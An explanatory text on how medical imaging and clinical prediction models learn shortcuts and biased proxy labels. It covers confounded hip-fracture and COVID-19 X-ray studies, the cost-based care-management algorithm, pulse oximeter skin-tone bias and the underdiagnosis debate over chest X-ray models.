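In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Each X-ray came with five facts about the patient, such as their age and whether they had recently fallen, and fourteen about the hospital process, such as the scanner, the technician and whether the order was a priority. They ran the images through a network pre-trained on everyday photographs, without changing its weights, and fitted simple classifiers to its output.

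The classifiers predicted all nineteen facts better than chance. They predicted the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and fracture with an AUC of 0.78. (*SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, misreports the 1.00 as the scanner predicting fractures perfectly.) A model that used only hospital-process variables, and no image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

To find out whether the image classifier was detecting fractures or circumstances, Badgeley and colleagues built several smaller test sets. Each had the same 207 fracture images and about as many images without a fracture, which they chose in different ways:

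| How they chose the images without a fracture | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar in age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar in all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Similar in all patient and hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

Results on the random set rule out the test sets' smaller size and 50% prevalence as explanations. Matching on age and sex barely changed the result, so an audit that stopped there would have passed a model that performed no better than chance.

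A different network still detected hip fractures after matching. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on an Australian network by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That network had about twice as many training images as the Mount Sinai classifier, a fracture prevalence of 12%, and a preliminary step that cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at high resolution. The Mount Sinai classifier was trained on only 572 fracture images, each shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels and then summarised in ten numbers, so the sign of fracture was faint, like the disease sign in the toy model. The Australian data also had fewer variables to match on, which made the test somewhat easier to pass.

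### COVID-19 and surgical ink

Early in the pandemic, developers of COVID-19 X-ray detectors had few positive images, so they combined collections. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call the result near worst-case confounding because every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. They rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and negative images from the NIH collection. Networks trained on it did well on held-out images from the same dataset but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

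DeGrave and colleagues tested several other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks had the same drop. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients may have had normal-looking lungs, but the drop remained when the researchers counted only positive patients whose radiologist had noted signs of the disease. They also trained networks on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region and the same research team had published both collections. These networks did well internally and poorly on the first dataset, so using apparently similar sources did not prevent the drop.

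DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image. In this pair, the swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had far less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds. A separate image-generating network, trained to make negative images look positive, altered the markers and borders but also made the lungs hazier, so the images also contained real signs of disease that a network could learn.

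Networks could still detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either correlates with COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a network can use it and perform well on an external test. So even the half of performance that remained in Spain was not all due to detecting disease.

Surgeons often mark suspicious moles with violet ink. Winkler and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of this ink in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. They photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, before and after marking them, and tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe on both sets of pictures. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign moles without ink and 58 with it, so specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. Sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100% because the network caught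 one more melanoma.

Since the moles were the same, the ink must have caused the change. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network learned to respond to ink because melanomas in its more than 120,000 training images had ink around them more often than benign moles did, but the experiment did not test this. Cropping the marked pictures to the mole raised specificity to 97.2%, higher than for the unmarked originals, so cropping did more than remove ink.

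### Knee X-rays and refried beans

The networks in these four studies predicted something an image can show. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) instead trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which an X-ray cannot show. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 article on the language used about AI, describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate. It notes that the experiment produced maps of supposedly important image regions, although no region of a knee reveals a person's diet.

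The likely explanation has the same shape as the pneumonia example:

marks on the X-ray ← clinic → diet

Eating habits and X-ray equipment both vary from place to place. According to Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, the features such networks use include differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. Attempts to remove these clues had little success because the networks found others, and they could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. Some of the signal may also have come from the patients' bodies, since men have larger knees and drink more beer on average.

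If the researchers had predicted knee pain five years ahead with the same accuracy, the result would have looked like a medical discovery. An AUC above 0.5 on held-out patients shows that the image and the label share some information, but that information may have nothing to do with the body. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging do not test for shortcuts or report on them.

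### Which confounders networks use, and in which layers

Hospital datasets contain dozens of confounders, which makes it hard to tell why a network uses one and not another. To test this, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, built datasets from breast MRI scans of more than 900 cancer patients at one university hospital. They trained networks to tell image slices with a tumour from slices without one. They picked patients for each dataset so that one feature matched the label completely. In one version, all tumour slices came from scanners with a 1.5-tesla magnetic field and all others from 3-tesla scanners. The validation images had the same association, while the test images came from randomly chosen patients.

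| Feature tied to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75–76% | 77–81% |
| Type of surgery | 70–75% | 74–77% |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Menopausal status | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Scanner field strength | 99% | 52–55% |
| Image upside down or not | 100% | 52% |

The ranges cover two types of network. Every feature predicted the training label perfectly, so the difference in reliance must come from how detectable each feature is in the images and how easily a network learns it. A patient's ethnicity or future surgery leaves at most a faint trace on a slice of breast tissue. Field strength affects the whole image, but Won and colleagues report that people cannot tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye, so looking through the images, which exposed the inverted colours at Mount Sinai, would not have found this shortcut. Ten repetitions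 with different patients gave the same result for field strength and for orientation. Features rarely predict the label perfectly in one hospital's routine data, although some did in the COVID-19 collections.

Researchers have also looked for shortcuts inside the network. The early layers of an image network generally detect simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine them into more complex ones. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, used a measure called prediction depth, which is roughly the earliest layer at which a simple classifier already agrees with the network's final answer. They found that a shortcut's visual complexity correlates with the depth at which it appears and with how much the model relies on it. This is modest evidence that ease of learning matters, since the correlation covers only a handful of shortcuts.

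Boland and colleagues (2025) attached a small classifier, or probe, to each of several layers of a trained network to measure how confidently the disease could be predicted from that layer. Shortcuts spread through the whole image, such as a change in noise, produced a different pattern across the layers from shortcuts confined to one spot. The researchers also trained a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the shortcut, then trained a "student" network on the confounded data while making it match the teacher's outputs at each layer. Matching at intermediate layers reduced reliance on the shortcut more than matching at the final layer alone, which suggests that the shortcut is not confined to the last layer. The researchers had added most of the shortcuts artificially, so the effects of real scanner differences may be distributed differently across the layers.

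A network can encode some of the information behind a shortcut before any medical training. In the hip study, the network was pre-trained only on everyday photographs, yet the scanner was the largest source of variation in its output, so the last layer only had to pick out that signal. Developers now reuse large pre-trained medical networks for many tasks, and *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in the shared layers can spread to all of them.

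### Missing values and treatments in hospital records

Doctors order a test more often when they expect an abnormal result, so the gaps in a hospital record reflect the staff's judgment as well as the patient's condition. *Conditional Generation of Medical Time Series for Extrapolation to Underrepresented Populations* (2022) measured how informative these gaps are, using intensive-care records in which most variables were missing more than 90% of the time. A model given the full records predicted ventilator use with an AUC of 0.811. A model given only a table of which values were missing had an AUC of 0.796.

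The timing of tests can be just as informative. In a study by Agniel and colleagues, cited by Badgeley and colleagues, the time of the order predicted death better than the result did for 68% of the laboratory tests associated with patients' deaths.

Treatments are an even stronger clue to the doctors' opinion of a patient. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, 2025) assembled records of 35,239 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that adding treatments such as antibiotics and ventilation substantially improved predictions. The gain could come from better information about how ill the patients were, or from the model using treatments to infer what the doctors thought.

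*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) separated these possibilities for a widely used commercial model from the records company Epic, which updates each patient's sepsis risk every 20 minutes. The model is a logistic regression, much simpler than a neural network, so shortcuts don't require deep learning. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.87 for predictions up to discharge and 0.62 for only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, the AUC was 0.47, no better than chance.

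In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of those orders came before the patient met the criteria, so the model was often warning doctors about patients they were already treating. Part of the fall may be due to the shorter record available early in a stay, which makes any prediction harder. Epic said in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that hospitals with other workflows had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes. Both can be true, since an alert may speed up care even when a doctor already suspects sepsis.

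The orders are mediators, as chest drains are. Because doctors everywhere place these orders, external validation is unlikely to expose a model that relies on them.

### When a shortcut carries real information

Doctors' suspicions are often right, and a test order placed at three in the morning is evidence about the patient, so it seems odd to call every use of such information an error. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a fully autonomous system can benefit from patient and hospital-process variables, whether or not anyone knows it is using them.

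Whether data on how often and when patients are measured improves predictions at other hospitals depends on where the model was trained. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) trained models to predict death using data from 7,762 intensive-care patients at one hospital. Adding the frequency and timing of measurements lowered the average loss by 0.0056 on later patients at the same hospital, but gave no clear benefit on 43,878 patients from 204 other hospitals. Trends in the measurements themselves, such as a rising heart rate, lowered the loss in both places. When Pike trained on patients from many hospitals, timing and frequency helped both at hospitals excluded from training and at the original hospital. Measurement habits seem to contain some information that holds across hospitals, but a model trained at a single hospital cannot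 separate it from local routine.

Information can also be reliable without being useful to the person reading the output. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network that assigns a higher pneumonia risk to any image from a portable scanner. Sicker patients get portable X-rays nearly everywhere, so the network would do well at new hospitals. But the doctor who ordered the scan already knows that the patient is too ill to move.

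If a network's output reflects a risk factor that the doctor already knows about, the doctor can count that factor twice and estimate the risk less accurately than without the network. Suppose that 3% of patients who have a hip X-ray have a fracture, and that a recent fall multiplies the odds by five, which raises the risk to 13%. If the network has picked up signs of the fall from the image, its output already includes this increase. A doctor who assumes the output reflects only the bone, and then adjusts for the fall, multiplies the odds by five again and gets 44%. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines the network's output with patient information as though the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model that used the image and the patient variables together. The difference is small, but AUC measures only how well patients are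 ranked by risk, not whether the estimated risks are too high.

An autonomous system avoids the double counting, but it still depends on the hospital's habits staying as they were.

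## When the labels themselves are biased

The hip-fracture model at Mount Sinai had the right target, a broken bone, but ranked patients by the wrong clues. Matching the test patients on those clues exposed the problem. A model can also use sensible evidence to accurately predict something other than the disease. This usually happens because it was trained on a proxy label, a recorded quantity such as cost or a billing code that stands in for the condition the developers care about. Such a model can pass every accuracy test because the test labels come from the same kind of record as the training labels. External validation does not help if the other hospitals use the same proxy.

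### Cost in place of illness

Many American hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose candidates for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex health problems more appointments and more attention from nurses. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had its inputs, scores and training target, along with the patients' later health, which outside researchers almost never get for commercial software. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

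The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had worse blood pressure and worse laboratory values for diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

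The researchers then compared costs, and the gap almost vanished. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm was therefore well calibrated in both groups for the thing it predicted. The trouble is that cost has two causes:

illness → cost ← access to care

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, time off work and patients' trust in their doctors. Because of this difference, even a more accurate cost predictor would underestimate illness in Black patients.

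To measure the effect on enrolment, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation used patients' actual illness counts, which no algorithm has in advance, so it is better to treat 46.5% as a measure of the gap than as a target for a new model. What a new model could achieve is clearer from a second experiment, in which they trained three models in the same way on the same kind of data, still without race, and changed only the label. For patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score:

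| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group, and the price was a moderately worse prediction of cost.

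Doctors who saw the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each score band would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

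There were reasons to choose cost as the label. Claims data record it thoroughly, sicker patients cost more on average, and care management programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged accuracy by cost prediction when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms. But evidence indicates that care management prevents sudden deterioration without lowering total costs, so illness or avoidable cost is a better label for its purpose.

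The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for illness. People who see a doctor less often receive fewer diagnoses, so the true difference in illness may well be larger than the measured one. Evidence of this quality is scarce for comparisons other than that between Black and White patients. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, finds that the evidence is deepest for Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

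### Diseases nobody tested for

A diagnosis enters a record only if the patient had the disease and somebody looked for it. Such labels are called selective labels. Untested patients are in the data and labeled as healthy, whereas in the broken ribs example of selection bias they were missing from the data altogether.

Doctors' decisions to order tests reveal a lot about their patients. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival, regardless of the result. Patients who had a test ordered were usually less likely to survive, but for 22 tests, such as those typical of routine check-ups, they were more likely to survive.

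The white blood cell count shows how strong the effect can be. Patients with a normal count from a 4 am test had a three-year survival of 85.4%. Among patients tested at 4 pm, survival was 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am unless they are worried. The clinical setting explained only part of this pattern.

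Agniel and colleagues predicted survival, which does not depend on who had a test, so doctors' decisions about testing affected only the inputs in their study. If a test result defines the label, those decisions affect the label too, and the model partly learns to predict who gets tested. A group with poorer access to testing then appears to have less disease than it does.

Restricting the data to patients with thorough records also favours sicker patients. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those in the fourth class of a standard scale of ill health had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the first, healthiest class.

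### When a third of the cases are missing

Suppose a disease affects 900 of 10,000 people in each of two groups, A and B. Doctors have diagnosed all 900 in group A but only 600 in group B, where tests are harder to get. A model flags 80% of the diagnosed patients in both groups and 10% of the healthy people. It flags only 60 of the 300 undiagnosed patients, because their records contain few of the visits and test orders that it associates with disease.

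| | Group A | Group B, from the records | Group B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 900 | 600 | 900 |
| Of these, flagged | 720 | 480 | 540 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Without the disease | 9,100 | 9,400 | 9,100 |
| Of these, flagged | 910 | 970 | 910 |
| False positive rate | 10.0% | 10.3% | 10.0% |

An auditor with only the records would find equal sensitivity and almost equal false positive rates. The positive predictive value would look lower in group B, at 33% against 44% in group A, but the auditor could attribute this to group B's lower recorded prevalence, 6% against 9%. The 60 undiagnosed patients whom the model correctly flagged also count as false alarms in the records.

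The size of the hidden gap depends on how well the model detects the undiagnosed cases. If s is its sensitivity among them, then

true sensitivity in group B = 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × s.

The true sensitivity is 53% if s is 0 and 87% if s is 100%, and the two groups really are equal if s is 80%. The recorded data are compatible with every value in that range, and more data of the same kind would not narrow it.

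### Labels from radiology reports

Software that labels X-rays from keywords in radiologists' reports, as is done for many collections, makes different errors. It can label "no sign of pneumonia" as positive because the phrase contains the word "pneumonia". "Cannot exclude pneumonia" has no clear yes-or-no label. The software can also miss a finding because the radiologist may leave it out of the report if the treating doctor already knows about it.

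For a rare disease, a low error rate is enough to spoil the labels. Suppose 100 of 10,000 X-rays show pneumonia, and the software correctly labels 90 of them but also wrongly labels 1% of the other 9,900. That makes 99 false labels among 189 positive ones. A perfect model that flagged exactly the 100 ill patients would have a measured sensitivity of 90 out of 189, or 48%. If a second hospital writes its reports in a more uniform style, and the software wrongly labels only 0.1% of them, the same perfect model would score 90% there. In this case the measured gap between hospitals is large and the true gap is zero, the reverse of the previous example. (The dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-ray models, in the next section, is partly about label errors.)

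If label errors follow a pattern visible in the images, a network can learn them too. For example, if one hospital's template mentions pneumonia in every report, a keyword search could produce false labels, which the hospital's scanner marks would then predict. Large language models might make fewer such mistakes than keyword searches, but Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, caution that the models' advantage in labelling general text needs to be retested on medical data.

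### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

Bias can also come from the measuring instrument. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and uses the absorption to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. The reference method is a laboratory measurement of arterial blood. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* showed in live pigs that skin pigment weakens the red signal's response to changes in oxygen, which distorts the reading.

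In a 2020 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, University of Michigan physicians compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial samples taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter gave a seemingly reassuring reading of 92% to 96% at their own hospital, arterial oxygen saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. NEJM Journal Watch describes a later comparison of more than 128,000 paired readings from three American centres, which also found that oximeters missed low oxygen more often in Black patients.

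Those studies used another proxy, recorded race, in place of skin colour. Later work has classified skin tone itself. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) analysed the OpenOximetry data and found that in 18.9% of observations from people with dark skin, the oximeter read 90% or more when the true oxygen saturation was below 90%, compared with 6.6% for light skin and 6.2% for medium.

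The most careful measurement so far is an English study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026). It measured the skin tone of 903 intensive-care patients with a spectrophotometer and tested five fingertip devices that the National Health Service had supplied for home use during the pandemic. At the same true oxygen level, readings were only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for dark skin than for light skin. But patients at home were told that they did not need to seek help if their reading was above 94%, and many patients have levels close to that threshold. Among patients whose true level was 92% or lower, the share with a reading above 94% ranged, depending on the device, from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, although false alarms were rarer for dark skin.

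The standard accuracy measure for these devices combines systematic and random error in one number, and it showed no consistent pattern by skin tone. An earlier study of 400 hospital patients found no effect of skin tone, while another of 394 found one; both judged skin tone subjectively. Martin and colleagues' patients were critically ill, and poor circulation in the fingers can worsen the bias, so the gap may be smaller in people at home.

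A clinical model can take an oximeter reading as an input or as a label. In *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) built the same model twice, once with oximeter readings and once with arterial values. The oximeter version was worse at predicting death for patients whose reading was more than 3% too high. Testing can reveal biased inputs like these if the outcome is as definite as death. If the reading is the label, as in a model that predicts low oxygen, the patients the device misses count as healthy in both the training and test data, so testing does not reveal the error.

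Subtracting a fixed amount based on a patient's race would not fix the readings. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) reports that oximeters overestimate oxygen saturation by an average of 2.6 points for Black patients and 1.7 for all patients together, but the difference between groups grows as the reading falls. A fixed correction would also not account for variation in skin tone within each race. Better hardware looks more promising. In the pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a prototype that used lasers instead of the usual light-emitting diodes gave almost the same readings for dark and light skin, though it is not yet approved for clinical use. American regulators have also drafted stricter testing rules for oximeters.

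### Checking the labels

The most direct remedy is a reference standard that does not depend on ordinary care, such as testing everyone in a random sample. In the example of the missing third, an auditor could test 500 of the 9,400 people in group B who have no diagnosis. This would find about 16 cases, of which the model would have flagged about three. That is enough to reveal a problem, but the 95% confidence interval for three out of 16 runs from 4% to 46%, so the true sensitivity in group B could be from about 55% to 69%. A precise figure would take thousands of tests. Blood tests on that scale are affordable, but nobody will biopsy thousands of apparently healthy people, and those who accept an invitation to a test may differ from those who decline.

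Hospital records miss some deaths, so even a label that doesn't depend on a doctor's suspicion can be biased. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compared the records of patients with advanced lung cancer with a national death index. Of the patients whose deaths were missing from the records, 74% had their last recorded activity within four months of dying. In training data they would look like people who had stopped coming. When the researchers simulated a database that captured only 63.4% of deaths, it overestimated median survival by 3.3 months in one treatment group. Linking records to a death index corrects most of this error, but death is a late and crude outcome for most diseases.

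Having experts relabel a sample works well against errors in software labels. In the pneumonia example, a radiologist could check the 189 positive labels in perhaps a day or two and would find about half of them wrong. Finding missed cases is much slower, because only about one in a thousand negative labels is wrong. Agreement between medical annotators is also often low, according to Tian and colleagues. Relabelling an entire large collection can cost millions of dollars and take years.

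A small number of errors can matter a good deal. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared automated selection of pneumonia patients with a hand-checked standard. The automated method was close to the standard overall, but its errors on a minority of cases substantially shifted the estimated mortality. Manual review found patients who did not belong in the group, and narrowing the group's definition improved the result but risked new biases that would be hard to estimate. Relabelling also cannot detect a disease that left no trace in the image or the record, so it would do little for the 300 undiagnosed people in group B.

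The easiest check is to evaluate the same scores against several outcomes, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost, avoidable cost and illness. Hospitals usually already have the data. If a model treats two groups equally on one outcome and unequally on another, at least one of the labels means something different in the two groups, and someone has to work out which. Agreement between outcomes is weaker evidence that the labels are unbiased, because outcomes from the same records can share a bias. For example, a patient who cannot get an appointment has low costs, few diagnoses and few laboratory results.

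## Whether models use race, sex and age

A biased label can make a model err more often in one group even if the network cannot tell who belongs to it. Many researchers worry about a more direct route, in which the network recognises a patient's race from the image and the diagnosis depends on it. The usual argument has three steps:

1. A network can detect a patient's race from an X-ray.
2. Disease models make different errors in different racial groups.
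3. Therefore disease models use race.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, still infers directly from the ability of chest X-ray models to predict race, sex and age that they were learning demographic shortcuts. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously in *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* that algorithms may exploit this information. An auditor needs to know whether a model uses it, because taking race out of the model will not help if the unequal errors have another cause.

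### Detecting race from an image

Neural networks can almost certainly detect race from chest X-rays. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race using three large collections of X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston; CheXpert, from Stanford; and a private one from Emory University. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99 on held-out images from the collection used for training and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from the other two. Networks also identified race from chest CT scans (AUC 0.96), X-rays of the neck (0.92) and mammograms (0.81). Radiologists generally consider it almost impossible to identify race from such images.

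Gichoya and colleagues found no ordinary explanation for the networks' ability to predict race from medical images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location still predicted race well, so the scanner, which was so informative in the hip-fracture study, is probably not the source of this ability.

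The researchers then damaged the images to find out where the signal was:

- Filtering out the coarse structure left pictures that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays, and the network still identified race well.
- Filtering out the fine detail hurt performance only when the blurring was severe.
- Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95. At 4 by 4 pixels, which is sixteen grey squares, it was still above chance.
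- Random noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80.
- Clipping the brightest pixels, to hide differences in bone density, left it at about 0.95.
- One ninth of the image was usually almost as good as the whole.

A developer therefore cannot crop or filter race out of a chest X-ray as one might crop out a ruler or a marker.

Results from other kinds of medical data are more mixed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, both at the original hospital and at new ones. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not carry over well to other hospitals. The experiments suggest that the networks predicting race were detecting known confounders that differ between racial groups. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?*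 that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

Most of these results come from networks trained to predict race. The results so far don't show how a model trained to predict disease uses the same pixels.

### Unequal errors in chest X-ray models

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained disease models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and all three combined, 707,626 images in total. The models received only the images. The researchers focused on the label "no finding", which means the labelling software found none of the listed diseases in the radiologist's report. A false positive for this label is an ill patient classified as healthy, so the false positive rate for "no finding" is the underdiagnosis rate. They trained each model five times, averaged the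 results and used a single threshold for all patients.

Only MIMIC-CXR recorded race and insurance. In that collection, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups usually had a higher rate than patients in one, although the smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

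Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined data, but in the NIH collection men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The NIH estimate for patients over 80 is based on only 37 images, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses that its doctors are studying.

Groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, so fewer of their healthy patients were called ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that random errors would raise both rates, and conclude that the models selectively miss disease in under-served groups. Predictive values showed the opposite pattern, with a "no finding" result more often correct for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. This conflict between fairness measures arises when prevalence differs between groups.

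### Other explanations for the gap

A model that ranks patients equally well in both groups but gives one group healthier scores throughout would also miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms in that group, because a single threshold cuts the two groups at different points. The pattern rules out plain noise, but several causes other than race could produce it.

Age is the obvious candidate. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, a reply to the study, give the share of X-rays labelled "no finding" in CheXpert:

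| | White women | Asian women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

A difference in prevalence cannot change an underdiagnosis rate by itself, because the rate is calculated only from ill patients. But a network that can tell from an image that a patient is young will give lower disease scores to all young patients, including the ill ones, as in the earlier example of the same shadow at 30 and 75. Black patients in CheXpert are on average five to eight years younger than White and Asian patients, so a network that used age and ignored race would still miss more disease in Black patients. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly objected in the same journal that the study had not adjusted for confounders.

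Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to the test labels. The researchers they criticized split the data at random, so any bias in the training labels is also in the test labels. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in a group have a disease, but the radiologists' reports mention it in only 350 of them. A model that correctly identified all 500 would appear to raise 150 false alarms, while one that reproduced the omissions exactly would get a perfect score. Testing on such data can therefore hide a model's unfairness or make a fair model look unfair.

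The objection is sound but does not explain this result. In the example, the correct model appears to overdiagnose the neglected group, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured more underdiagnosis in under-served groups. Biased test labels could be hiding part of that gap, but they would not make a fair model appear to underdiagnose these groups more.

The labels also contain random errors. CheXpert's labeling software had an F1 score of 0.76 for "no finding" when compared with radiologists. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a perfect score is 1. Errors at that rate make estimates for small combined groups, such as young Hispanic women, unreliable.

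Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They wrote that their labels might already contain doctors' biases, and that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs, because missing more disease in one group disadvantages its members whatever the reason. They were also sceptical of setting a separate threshold for each group, because small groups give unreliable thresholds, the number of thresholds grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and racial categories have unclear boundaries. They are right that an age effect does not remove the harm, but it does change what a developer should try to fix.

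### Equalising the test patients

The three authors of the reply, with one colleague from Imperial College London, then tested the age explanation. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained disease models on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR and chose the threshold that gave a 20% false positive rate over all patients. They then resampled the test patients so that White, Asian and Black patients were equally numerous, with the same ages and the same prevalence of disease. The underdiagnosis rates, again measured with the "no finding" label, were:

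| Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |

The racial gap vanished in one collection and shrank from eight points to two in the other. Changing the number of healthy patients cannot affect the underdiagnosis rate, so the improvement must have come from equalising age or from a different mix of diseases among the ill. Another experiment also supports this explanation. The underdiagnosis rate for Black patients was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR, whether the model was trained on the same collection or the other one. This evidence is weaker because the two collections could share a bias.

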